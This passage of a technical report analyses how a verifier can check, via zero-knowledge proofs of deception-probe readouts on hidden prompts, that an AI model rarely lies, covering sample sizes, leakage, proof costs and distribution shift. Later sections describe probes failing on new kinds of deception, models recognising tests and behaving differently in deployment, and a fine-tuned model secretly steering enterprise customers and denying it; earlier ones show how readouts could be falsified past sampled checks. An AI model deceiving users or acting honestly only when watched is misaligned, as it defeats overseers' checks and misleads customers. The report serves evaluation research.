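For ten versions and $r = 0.001$, about 9,900 hidden prompts are enough. If B drew new prompts for each version, it would need about 5,300 each time for the same overall guarantee, or 53,000 in total. Reuse therefore means B has fewer prompts to write, but the model has more to process, about 99,000 over the ten checks. The larger set also gives an honest model more chances to fail. With a false alarm on 1 in 30,000 prompts, it would pass each check only about 72% of the time, so the parties would need a stricter threshold.

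This argument depends on A receiving very little information. If the enclave also sent A each prompt's readout to 8 bits, one check would have $256^n$ possible results. Each extra prompt would multiply the possible results by 256 but reduce a bad model's chance of passing by only 0.1%, so the bound would be useless for any $n$.

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to give more informative answers safely. An analyst has some training data and can ask about a hidden dataset only through an algorithm that adds random noise. If the average of some quantity is similar on both datasets, the algorithm returns the training average, which the analyst could have computed alone. If the averages differ, it returns a noisy version of the hidden average and uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden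 dataset, and the number of answers that use the budget can grow roughly with the square of that size. The method works well for quantities such as accuracy, where an error of one or two percentage points is acceptable. But it would need on the order of a million hidden prompts to tell an alarm rate of 0.1% from zero, so the plain pass bit is better for A's check.

One drawback is that an honest A can't find out why its model failed. B could give A the prompts that raised alarms and replace them with new ones, but B should then account for what those prompts reveal to A when deciding how often to reuse the remaining prompts.

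### What readouts reveal about the model

B can learn from the check too. If B may choose any prompts and receives all 3,000 readouts at 8 bits each, it gets up to 24,000 bits of information, compared with at most one bit if A proves only that the model passed. B could learn a good deal about what the model can do from 24,000 bits, but it couldn't copy the model, since a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights has 560 billion bits.

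For example, B could write two transcripts that differ only in a technical claim, such as which of two chip designs works. If the deception probe responds to statements that the model represents as false, the transcript with the higher readout contains the claim that the model represents as false. B could ask 1,500 questions like this in one check, including some that A's product refuses to answer. If B could also choose the probe, it could calculate the activations themselves. Each readout is a linear equation in the activations, so 5,000 readouts with independent sets of coefficients would let B calculate a vector of 5,000 activations for that input, up to rounding.

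Zero knowledge doesn't prevent any of this. It guarantees that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, but the parties decide what the statement contains. If they agreed to make the weights themselves the output, the proof would still be zero-knowledge, and B would have the model. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference* defines the property with an exception for whatever the output and the public inputs already disclose. Under that paper's protocol, the customer receives the model's outputs on every test example and computes the accuracy from them.

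A should therefore disclose only a combined result. The pass bit is the safest, and the number of alarms among 3,000 prompts reveals at most 12 bits. An average readout can reveal individual values, because B can ask for the average over 3,000 prompts and then over the same set with one prompt left out. A should also limit what an enclave outputs, because if B supplies a scoring program that A can't inspect, the program could hide pieces of the weights in the last digits of a score.

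Even a pass bit reveals a lot if B can repeat the check. After a failure, B could split the prompts in half, check each half and continue with one that fails. In about 12 rounds, this would isolate a prompt that raised an alarm. By checking a single prompt against a different threshold each time, B could work out an 8-bit readout in eight rounds. The parties should fix the threshold, the minimum number of prompts and the maximum number of rounds before the first check. If they allow ten rounds and each returns only a pass bit, B learns at most ten bits.

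An agreed generator also protects A, because B can't choose the prompts. Even if A disclosed individual readouts, they would concern ordinary office tasks. A secret generator removes this protection, because B could hide its technical questions in the code. If these questions were common, A would probably find some by inspecting 500 prompts, and the pass bit would limit what B learned from any that A missed.

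B has to read A's replies to the positive controls, but these reveal less than readouts would, because customers can already see such replies. A doesn't need to reveal which controls raised an alarm.

The proof system may also limit the number of rounds. *Sable* estimates that proofs like its own, which reopen the committed weights each time, would leak a closed model after about 20,000 proofs. With 3,000 proofs per check, A would reach that point during the seventh check. FlashProve hides the weights but can produce at most 688,127 batches of proofs for one commitment. That is enough for more than 5,000 checks if A puts 24 prompts in each batch, though proofs for customers who challenge a reply count towards the same limit. The design from Song has no such limit, because it masks the weights with fresh random values in every proof.

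## How many inputs to test and what a clean result shows

The office-assistant check uses 3,000 prompts because A wants to claim an alarm rate below 0.1%. If the true alarm rate is $r$ and the prompts are independent draws from $D$, each prompt avoids an alarm with probability $1 - r$, so all $n$ avoid one with probability $(1-r)^n$. B can rule out any rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that B can't rule out satisfies

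$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \iff r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$ when $r$ is small, and $\ln 20$ is 2.996. With no alarms on 300 prompts the upper limit is 1%, and with none on 3,000 it is 0.1%. The number of prompts the generator could produce doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 draws give the same limit whether $D$ contains a million prompts or a trillion.

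A limit ten times lower needs ten times as many prompts. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional prompts. The limit is $4.6/n$ at 99% confidence and $6.9/n$ at 99.9%, so B could reduce a bad model's chance of passing from 5% to 0.1% by using about 6,900 prompts instead of 3,000.

### What 95% confidence means

The 5% is the chance that a model with an alarm rate of 0.1% passes the check. The chance that a passing model is bad also depends on how many of the models checked are bad.

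Suppose 100 developers take the check. Half have honest models that raise a false alarm on 1 in 30,000 prompts, and half have bad models that raise an alarm on 1 in 1,000. About 45 honest models and two or three bad ones will pass, so about 5% of the passing models are bad. If 90 of the 100 models were bad, about nine honest models and four or five bad ones would pass, so a third of the passing models would be bad. The check is equally strict in both cases. B therefore has to combine the result with what it already believed about A.

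A clean result also doesn't mean the alarm rate is zero. If A's assistant writes a million replies a day to prompts like those in $D$, a rate just under 0.1% means almost 1,000 alarms a day.

### The rate an honest model must meet

A pass guarantees an alarm rate below 1 in 1,000, but an honest model needs a rate of about 1 in 30,000 to pass 90% of the time. A model with a rate of 1 in 3,000 passes only 37% of the time, even though its rate is well below 1 in 1,000.

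The parties can narrow this gap by testing more prompts and allowing a few alarms. In each row below, a model with an alarm rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing, and an honest model has at least a 90% chance.

| Honest model's false-alarm rate | Alarms allowed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 7 | 13,100 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 17 | 25,500 |

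The later rows require more prompts, but they let the parties lower the threshold and so catch more deception. A and B might well prefer the second row to the first, since it allows the probe to flag three times as many honest replies and requires only 58% more prompts.

Testing more prompts doesn't help if honest replies raise alarms more often than the claim allows. If 1% of honest replies raise alarms, for example, the parties have to tolerate some alarm rate $t$ of at least 1% and test whether the model exceeds it. They can use the accuracy test from *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, which allows a rate of up to $t + \delta$ on the sample and guarantees a true rate of at most $t + 2\delta$.

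The margin $\delta$ allows for luck in the draw. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of failing a good model and the chance of passing a bad one are each at most $p$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/p)}{2\delta^2}.$$

For error probabilities of at most 0.001, the paper suggests 10,000 inputs with a margin of 0.02, or 40,000 with a margin of 0.01. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

If A and B tolerate an alarm rate of 1%, the smaller test allows up to 300 alarms on 10,000 prompts, and passing it guarantees a rate of at most 5%. The larger test allows up to 800 alarms on 40,000 prompts, and passing it guarantees at most 3%. A model with a true rate of 2.9% would usually pass the smaller test, although that is nearly three times the rate the parties meant to tolerate. A should therefore aim for 1% before the check, and B should plan for 5% after a pass on the smaller test.

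Hoeffding's inequality is convenient because it holds for any true rate and for averages of any bounded quantity. But it allows for as much random variation as a rate near 50% would produce, and results vary far less when the rate is near 1%. Using exact binomial probabilities, about 2,000 prompts are enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 3% with the same error probabilities. At very low rates, Hoeffding's inequality requires far more prompts than necessary. To tell 0% from 0.1%, it requires about 15 million prompts, while the rule of no alarms requires 6,900.

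*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* calls its sample sizes reasonable because datasets often contain tens or hundreds of thousands of records. This is probably right for small models on tabular data. But for a large language model, where every prompt needs its own large computation, A and B should use the exact probabilities.

### Near-duplicates, rare categories and several probes

All these formulas assume independent draws. Suppose experts write 300 task records and the generator adds ten different user messages to each. If whether A's model lies depends mainly on the record, the ten prompts that share a record tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, 3,000 prompts give no more information than 300, and the upper limit goes back up to 1%.

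For less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the sample size by $1 + (m-1)c$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per record and $c$ is the correlation between alarms on the same record. With ten prompts per record and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones, and the limit is 0.28%. The parties cannot estimate $c$ from a test without alarms, so the cautious choice is to count records instead of prompts.

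The generator could instead pick one of the 300 records at random for every prompt. The draws would then be independent, and the 0.1% limit would be correct for $D$, even though many prompts would be near-duplicates. But $D$ would contain only 300 situations, so the limit would be weak evidence about office tasks in general.

A clean result on the whole sample gives only a weak limit for rare categories. Suppose 1% of the prompts in $D$ concern reports to a regulator, where a lie would do unusual harm. About 30 of the 3,000 prompts will be of this kind, and a clean result on 30 prompts gives an upper limit of almost 10%. The model could deceive regulators often and still meet the overall limit. To get the category's limit down to 1%, B needs 300 such prompts. Drawing them separately takes 300 draws, compared with about 30,000 if B draws from all of $D$.

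The separate draw changes the overall limit, because the sample no longer has the same mix as $D$. Let category $j$ make up a share $w_j$ of $D$ and contribute $n_j$ test prompts. A clean result on all of them limits $\sum_j n_j r_j$ to about 3, where $r_j$ is the alarm rate in category $j$. The overall rate $\sum_j w_j r_j$ is highest if all the alarms are in the category with the fewest test prompts for its size:

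$$r_{\text{overall}} \le 3 \cdot \max_j \frac{w_j}{n_j}.$$

With 300 prompts about regulators and 2,970 about everything else, the overall limit is still 0.1%, and the quota adds only 270 prompts. If the parties kept the total at 3,000 and split it equally between the two categories, the overall limit would rise to about 0.2%. They should also agree on the categories before the draw. Otherwise B could search the results for a category in which the limit looks alarming only because few prompts fell into it.

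A and B may also want to run several probes, for example one for deception and four for other kinds of misconduct. If a pass requires no alarms from any of the five, B needs no extra prompts, because a model that exceeds the limit on one probe still has at most a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without setting off that probe. But honest models fail more often, because each probe adds its own false alarms. If these are independent and each probe flags 1 in 30,000 honest replies, an honest model passes only about 61% of the time.

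If A could instead pass by satisfying any one of the five probes, the test would need about 4,600 prompts, the same number as for five attempts with one probe. In either case, the extra probes add little to the proof because they all read activations from the same forward pass.

### From an alarm rate to a rate of deception

To get a limit on the rate of deceptive replies, B has to divide the limit on the alarm rate by the share of deceptive replies that the probe catches. With 3,000 clean prompts, the limit on the alarm rate is 0.1%. If the probe catches 80% of deceptive replies, the limit on their rate is 0.1% / 0.8 = 0.125%.

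The parties have to estimate the 80% catch rate from positive controls, which adds uncertainty. If the probe caught 80 of 100 controls, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 71%. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error each for the catch rate and the alarm rate, B gets a limit of about 0.17% at 95% confidence. More controls would reduce this added uncertainty with fairly little extra work.

It is much harder to know whether the 80% catch rate holds for the model's own lies on the prompts in $D$. Moustafa and colleagues tested a probe that caught 99% of one kind of lie and 10% of another. With a catch rate of 10%, the same clean result limits deception only to 1%, and with a catch rate of zero it sets no limit. The catch rate can also vary within $D$. If A's model lied mostly in long technical reports, and the probe worked poorly on those, a good average catch rate on the controls would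 be misleading.

### What the proofs cost

In 2024, the largest language models with zero-knowledge proofs had 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that zkLLM, the system that handled them, took around 15 minutes per proof. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would take 750 hours, or about a month, on one prover. Xia and colleagues list a more exact 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on one A100 GPU, which lowers the total to about 670 hours.

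Provers have become much faster since then:

| System | Model parameters | Tokens per sequence | GPU | Hides the weights | Time for 3,000 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | Yes | 670 hours |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 512 | A100 | Yes | 109 hours, for the main operations only |
| *Sable* (2026), one at a time | 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | No | 77 hours |
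| *Sable* (2026), four at a time | 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | No | 53 hours |
| FlashProve (2026), 24 at a time | 400 billion, about 16 billion active per token | 1,024 | H100 | Yes | 8 hours |

Xia and colleagues warn that published times like these aren't directly comparable, because the systems differ in hardware, security level and number format as well as length. FlashProve is still much faster, taking about 0.009 seconds per token compared with zkLLM's 0.39 or so, for a similar number of active parameters. Part of the difference comes from the newer GPU.

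Anthropic measured FlashProve's speed itself, but it has published the code. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the prover needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory alongside the GPU and takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, so B would receive about 56 gigabytes for the whole check. Verifying one proof takes about 21 seconds on a single processor thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads. B should give each proof one thread and check 24 proofs at once. Checking them all would then take about 45 minutes if B's machine has enough memory.

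An older system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Anthropic's technical account, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). At that speed, the 3,000 prompts would take almost five years.

FlashProve would still need changes before A could use it. Infobae lists a maximum context of 1,024 tokens, which has to hold both the task record and the reply. The model also has to be a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. *Sable* reports that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but its rule is looser than requiring the most likely token each time. A would have to add the strict rule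 and the probe. Without the strict rule, A could replace a dishonest reply with a slightly less likely honest one. Both additions would probably take little computation compared with the forward pass.

At FlashProve's speed, 300 prompts take about 46 minutes and the 40,000 in the larger Hoeffding test take about 103 hours. The proofs are independent, so ten GPUs would need about a tenth of the time. In a month, one GPU could cover 3,000 prompts in 2024 and can now cover about 300,000 shorter ones, which could support a limit of 1 in 100,000. But for an honest model to be likely to pass under the rule of no alarms, the probe could then raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 3 million replies. At limits this low, the probe's false alarms would probably be a bigger obstacle than the proving time.

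### Batching

FlashProve gets part of its speed from proving 24 sequences together. Some of the work of producing a proof depends on the model and hardly at all on the input. In proofs of low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a small add-on to a fixed model, Xia and colleagues found that opening the commitment to the fixed weights took nearly the same amount of work for 64 tokens as for 2,048, while the work on activations grew with the number of tokens.

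Measurements on GPT-2 models in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) fit this pattern. Raising the context from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8, so the time per token fell by more than three quarters. Context length affected proving time much more than weight precision did, so A would save little time by rounding its weights more coarsely.

To see how a batch shares the cost of the weights, take one layer that multiplies a weight matrix $M$ by the activation vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{24}$ of 24 prompts. The prover commits to these vectors and to the claimed products $z_1, \dots, z_{24}$. The verifier then sends random coefficients $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{24}$, and the prover shows that

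$$M \sum_{i=1}^{24} \lambda_i v_i = \sum_{i=1}^{24} \lambda_i z_i.$$

If even one product is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ, because the prover had to commit before it knew the coefficients. A single multiplication by $M$ therefore checks all 24 prompts. Real systems combine this idea with sumcheck.

The savings are limited because the prover can't share work on the non-linear functions or the attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones. *Sable* proves four sequences of 4,096 tokens together in 253 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for four separate proofs. One sequence of 16,384 tokens has the same total number of tokens but takes 398 seconds, because attention requires more computation per token as a sequence gets longer. A should therefore batch its prompts as separate sequences and not join them into one long text.

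Batching doesn't weaken the check. B still gets a proof of the condition on every readout, so all 3,000 prompts count towards the limit.

### Checking only part of the computation

Other protocols reduce proving time much more by leaving most of the computation unproved. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* checks activations only along a few random paths through the network, which cuts the prover's time from minutes to milliseconds.

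The argument for the path test's security is that two models with very different outputs must also differ in many of their activations. A simpler test that picked single neurons at random didn't work well because the differences appeared mainly in late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. Following a whole path ties the output to the known input. In experiments on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the path test caught substituted models, and none of the several natural ways of forging activations that were tried got past it.

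B would give up two kinds of assurance. The protocol as built isn't zero-knowledge, since the prover reveals the activations that the verifier checks. And the formal guarantee covers only the use of a substantially different model, while the evidence that the protocol catches other kinds of cheating is experimental. A could easily falsify a readout with a small change. Suppose layer 40 has 5,000 activations, and A changes one of them by enough to lower a readout from 1.3 to 0.9, then continues the computation honestly from there. A random path that starts at the readout has a 1 in 5,000 chance of testing the false activation. Even 100 paths would find it only about 2% of the time.

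Song's design keeps the weights secret, but it too checks only random parts of the computation. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$, the same formula as for clean prompts, with pieces of computation in place of prompts. Song calculates that a proof needs 315 samples to rule out errors in half of the computation and 2,073 to rule out errors in a tenth of it, which takes about 6.6 times as much work. Catching errors in one part in a million would take more than 200 million samples, and a full proof would take less work long before that point.

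To save work, A could also run all 3,000 prompts, commit to the readouts and fully prove only a random 300 of them. This is no better than testing 300 prompts. If the model's alarm rate is 0.1%, about three of the 3,000 prompts will raise alarms. If A falsified those three readouts, a random selection of 300 would miss all of them about 73% of the time.

Sampled protocols are more useful for checking that the approved model answers customers' queries. A provider that switches to a cheaper model gets much of the computation wrong, so a modest number of samples will reveal the switch. Customers could also challenge far more replies than they could with full proofs. The path test would protect them less if A secretly deployed a lightly fine-tuned copy, whose outputs might differ from the approved model's on only a few prompts.

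## When deployment inputs differ from the test inputs

The 0.1% limit on the alarm rate holds for prompts from $D$, the output of the agreed generator. A's customers will send the office assistant prompts from a different distribution, the deployment distribution $Q$. How much a clean test on $D$ implies about $Q$ depends on how the two differ.

### Carrying the limit over to deployment

Suppose no prompt is more than $w$ times as likely in deployment as in the test, so that $Q(x) \le w\,D(x)$ for every $x$. Adding up the probabilities of all the prompts that raise an alarm gives

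$$\rho_Q(W) = \sum_{x:\,S_W(x) > \tau} Q(x) \;\le\; w \sum_{x:\,S_W(x) > \tau} D(x) = w\,\rho_D(W).$$

With $w = 20$, the limit of 0.1% becomes 2%.

The generator puts bad news in half of its prompts. If only 5% of real tasks go wrong and the prompts are otherwise alike, a prompt with good news is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 times as likely in deployment as in the test, and one with bad news is a tenth as likely. So $w$ is 1.9 and the limit is 0.19%. Testing the dangerous cases more often than they occur in deployment therefore raises the limit by less than a factor of two.

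Testing a kind of prompt too rarely raises the limit much more. Reports to a regulator make up 1% of $D$, but they might make up 20% of the requests from a bank, which gives $w = 20$ and a limit of 2%. The quota of 300 such prompts lowers the bank's limit to about $3 \times 0.2/300$, or 0.2%, if those prompts and the 2,970 about everything else are all clean.

The second measure is the total variation distance $d$, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts:

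$$d = \max_A |Q(A) - D(A)|, \qquad \rho_Q(W) \le \rho_D(W) + d.$$

For the bank, $d$ is 0.19 and the limit is 19.1%, far worse than 2%. But $d$ is more useful when a small share of the requests is entirely new. Suppose 1% of real requests include a spreadsheet, which the generator never produces, and the rest follow $D$. Then $w$ is infinite, but $d$ is only 0.01, so the overall limit is 1.1%. This limit allows for every request with a spreadsheet raising an alarm, so neither argument limits the alarm rate for a customer who sends only spreadsheets.

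The two arguments can be combined. If the generator cannot produce a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment inputs, and the density ratio for the rest is at most $w$, the alarm rate is at most $(1-\varepsilon)\,w\,\rho_D + \varepsilon$. For a bank where spreadsheets make up 1% of inputs, this bound is about 3%.

The density-ratio argument also limits the rate of deception itself, because the prompt and the committed model together determine the reply. If the probe catches 80% of the deceptive replies on $D$, then at most 0.125% of replies on $D$ are deceptive, and with $w = 20$, at most 2.5% are deceptive in deployment. The deployment limit holds even if the probe works badly on the bank's prompts, as long as the 80% figure is correct for $D$.

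B could try to compensate for a large $w$ by testing more prompts. To get a limit of 0.1% in deployment when $w = 20$, it would need about 60,000 clean prompts. At FlashProve's speed, the proofs would take one GPU about a week, but an honest model that triggers a false alarm on 1 in 30,000 prompts would pass only 14% of the time.

### Whether anyone can know w or d

For open-ended text, the literal values of $w$ and $d$ are useless. Customers make typing errors, mention real colleagues and paste in parts of email threads, so almost every prompt they write has probability zero under $D$. This makes $w$ infinite and $d$ close to 1.

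The numbers in the examples above came from sorting prompts into groups, such as good and bad news. A could count how often each group occurs in deployment, and the parties could calculate $w$ and $d$ from the counts. But this assumes that each group has the same alarm rate in the test as in deployment, and A can't check this by counting. For example, the generator's reports to regulators might be a few tidy paragraphs while the bank's are forty pages long, and this difference could change the alarm rate.

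Showing that $d$ is large is much easier than showing that it is small. B could train a classifier to tell test prompts from real ones, using equal numbers of each. If it is right with probability $a$ on new examples, then $d$ is at least $2a - 1$, so an accuracy of 95% means that $d$ is at least 0.9. An accuracy of 50% would not show that $d$ is small, because a better classifier might still tell the prompts apart. B would also need real prompts, which A's customers may not want to share.

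A and B should therefore state $w$ as an assumption in the claim, for example that no listed category is more than 20 times as common in use as in the test. A customer who knows its own requests can then judge whether the claim covers them.

### Changes in the model and changes in the probe

A clean test result can mislead in two ways when the model receives prompts unlike any in the test. The model may start to deceive people, in which case a working probe would raise alarms that did not occur during the test. Or the probe may stop measuring deception, so its readouts stay low whatever the model does.

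B can separate the two with positive controls from the new domain. If B is worried about the bank's work, it can collect known lies about banking, with honest counterparts, and ask A to prove the readouts. If the probe detects the lies, a clean result on banking prompts is informative. If it doesn't, more banking prompts won't help until A fits a better probe.

#### New kinds of deception

Deception probes often fail on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The training data covered false answers the model was told to give, deception in role play, and MASK prompts on which the model contradicted its own beliefs. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. But in the largest model, the probe trained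 on instructed false answers had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, meaning that it scored the honest reply as more deceptive in about 85% of pairs of one honest and one deceptive reply.

Kumar also retrained the probes at the best layer for the new kind of deception and reports that this didn't help. The details are hard to assess, because the average AUROC for transfer at the original layers is 0.60 in this analysis but 0.42 in the main results for the same model.

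Changes of style also hurt probe performance. When the largest model had to answer in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a sarcastic speaker, the probe at layer 27 had an average AUROC of 0.485. Kumar calls this a complete collapse, but much of it came from the choice of layer, since an ordinary probe at layer 34 averaged about 0.92 on the same styles. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average on the other four from 0.92 to 0.98. A and B should compare layers on varied text, because a probe at a layer that looks perfect on plain answers may perform poorly on other text.

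Kumar also found that between 29% and 41% of the replies labelled deceptive in the instructed data were correct, because the model had failed to lie. The probe detected these as well as it detected the real lies, so it may have responded to the instruction to deceive rather than to lying, and a customer's prompt won't contain that instruction. *Rift* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a probe trained on lies about 12 historical facts had an AUROC of 1.000 on geography and science. But the paper warns of a similar problem, that the probe may have learned the template of the lies.

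Broader training data seem to help probes work on new kinds of input. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 types, and in half of them the model contradicts a fact established earlier in the conversation. The probes also detected several kinds of lie that a reader can't recognise from the transcript. For example, models developed in China often repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on these answers, except in the smallest model. A language model labelled the answers, and the test excluded those with uncertain labels, so detection in deployment is probably harder.

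*Telling FIBS* also tested eight models fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. For five of them, the probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997. For a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, it was only 0.63, though it rose to 0.93 once the transcript contained an example of the behaviour. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) presents evidence that models trained for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. A low score might therefore not mean that the probe failed, since a model that doesn't believe it has a hidden goal isn't lying when it denies having one.

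A probe that transfers well may still detect less than A and B want. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) observes that developers present some probes as deception detectors even though the probes were trained only to detect lies. The FIBS probes are explicitly lie detectors. They target statements that the model believes to be false, so they aren't meant to detect an assistant misleading its user by omission.

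#### New languages

The evidence on languages is better, but most of it concerns truthfulness rather than deception. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested probes that detect hallucinations, or false statements the model makes by mistake, in three language models. Probes trained on English or Hindi had AUROCs between 0.876 and 0.991 on Hinglish, which mixes the two. Probes trained on Hindi did about as well as those trained on Hinglish, while probes trained on English lost 0.043 on average.

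But a fixed threshold can fail even when the AUROC is high. Suppose every readout is 0.5 lower in Hindi than in English. The AUROC is the same in both languages because the order of the readouts hasn't changed, but a lie with a readout of 1.3 in English has a readout of 0.8 in Hindi, which is below the threshold of 1. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) makes this point about probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem, which can rank problems well while being systematically too confident. A and B fixed $\tau$ on the generator's prompts, so they need separate calibration data for each language the claim covers.

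#### Long inputs and agent tasks

Length can be a severe problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes learned only from shorter prompts and conversations. The long test prompts hid a harmful request among whole code repositories, in a format where harmless examples averaged over 900,000 tokens. The results depended mainly on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

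| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

As with the assistant's replies, taking the mean dilutes a short signal and taking the maximum adds false alarms, but both effects are much larger here. The third probe, which uses learned weights, avoids most of both errors. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much.

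If A later raised the office assistant's limit from 200 tokens to 20,000, the parties would have to recalibrate the threshold. These probes score users' requests rather than the model's own deceptions, but combining token scores should have much the same effect in both cases.

For agents that work through many steps, *Telling FIBS* gives the best results so far. The agents had an ordinary computer task and, in some runs, instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the test added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and the probe compared the activations for "yes" and "no". The best AUROCs were 0.987 on SHADE-Arena (14 scenarios, 700 runs) and 0.980 on BashArena (628 tasks, 3,140 runs). The strongest language model monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

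Transfer from mostly simple conversations to long agent runs is impressive. But the recall figures use thresholds set on the same honest steps used for testing, which fixed the false-alarm rate at 1%. A and B have to set their threshold in advance, and these figures don't show how far their false-alarm rate would then be from 1%. On BashArena, the general question gave too many false positives in long runs, so the test had to ask explicitly about a hidden side task, but in deployment nobody knows which misconduct to ask about.

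### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it can tell a test from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the prompts in MASK. A developer can look for signs of this awareness in a model's written reasoning, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

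Fresh random prompts don't solve this. The beacon prevents A from knowing which 3,000 prompts the generator will produce, but every one of them contains a neat task record followed by a question about how the task went. A model that is honest whenever it sees this pattern will pass however many prompts are used. The limit on its alarm rate is then correct for $D$ but doesn't apply to deployment, because $D$ contains only prompts that look like tests. This can happen without A intending it. If A trained the model to be honest mainly on similar prompts, the model might have learned to be honest only when it sees the pattern.

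#### The argument from indistinguishable models

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this concern as a theorem about tests that observe only behaviour. Let $Z$ be whatever a model can observe that carries information about whether it is in a test. Suppose one model is aligned everywhere, while another behaves identically on every input the test can reach and differently elsewhere. Every possible test result is as likely from one model as from the other, so no rule based on the results can tell them apart, and more data of the same kind won't help.

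The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the interesting question is whether such models are realistic. Santos-Grueiro first simulates an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. Guardrails always mark the safe path in the tests but are present only half the time in deployment. An agent that takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails failed in 0.008% of test runs and 48.4% of deployment runs. If the layouts differ only in the guardrails, $d$ is 0.5, and the total variation argument allows a failure rate of up to 50%, which is only slightly above the agent's rate in deployment.

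In the second demonstration, Llama-3.2-3B was fine-tuned to output one label when the system prompt announced a test and another when it announced deployment. On new requests with the same two system prompts, the model chose the right label every time. A few hundred training steps were enough to produce this switch, but the cue was explicit and the output was just a label. With reworded system prompts, only 15.9% of the outputs were correct. Two thirds contained no valid label, although Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop as evidence of how uncertain the underlying behaviour is. The deployment label appeared only once in the 2,880 trials with reworded prompts. An auditor who varied the wording would therefore have found broken outputs, but hardly any sign of the deployment behaviour.

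Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ. If $I$ is the mutual information, in nats, between $Z$ and the setting (test or deployment), the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in the two settings is at most $\sqrt{2I}$. For readouts, this means the alarm rate can't change if the model can't distinguish the settings. But using this limit to keep any increase in the alarm rate to at most 0.1 percentage points requires $I$ to be at most $5 \times 10^{-7}$. This is so strict that someone guessing whether a prompt came from the test or from a customer could be right only about 50.05% of the time.

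#### What changes when the verifier reads internals

Santos-Grueiro suggests examining activations to get around this problem. Activations can distinguish two models that give the same answers if the models compute those answers differently on some of the test inputs. In *Telling FIBS*, for example, two fine-tuned models deny having the same hidden goal, but one is lying and the other is telling the truth. The transcripts have the same structure, so a test of behaviour alone could not have separated the lies from the honest denials, but a probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995.

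The theorem still applies, however, with readouts in place of behaviour. A and B observe only one probe on inputs from $D$, and a bad model can have the same readouts there as a good one. Another model in *Telling FIBS* comes close to this case. Its system prompt states whether the user is a free or an enterprise customer. For enterprise customers, the model steers GPU questions towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers. For free customers, it flagged only 2% of the same denials, no more than its false-alarm rate.

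*Telling FIBS* suggests that the model behaves as a different persona for free customers, one that in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe worked correctly and there was no lie to detect. But if all of B's test prompts came from free customers, A would pass, and its enterprise customers would get the biased advice. Reading internals helps when the bad model computes something different during the test, but not when the objective is inactive until deployment. Someone could also deliberately plant a much rarer condition.

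#### What realistic prompts can do

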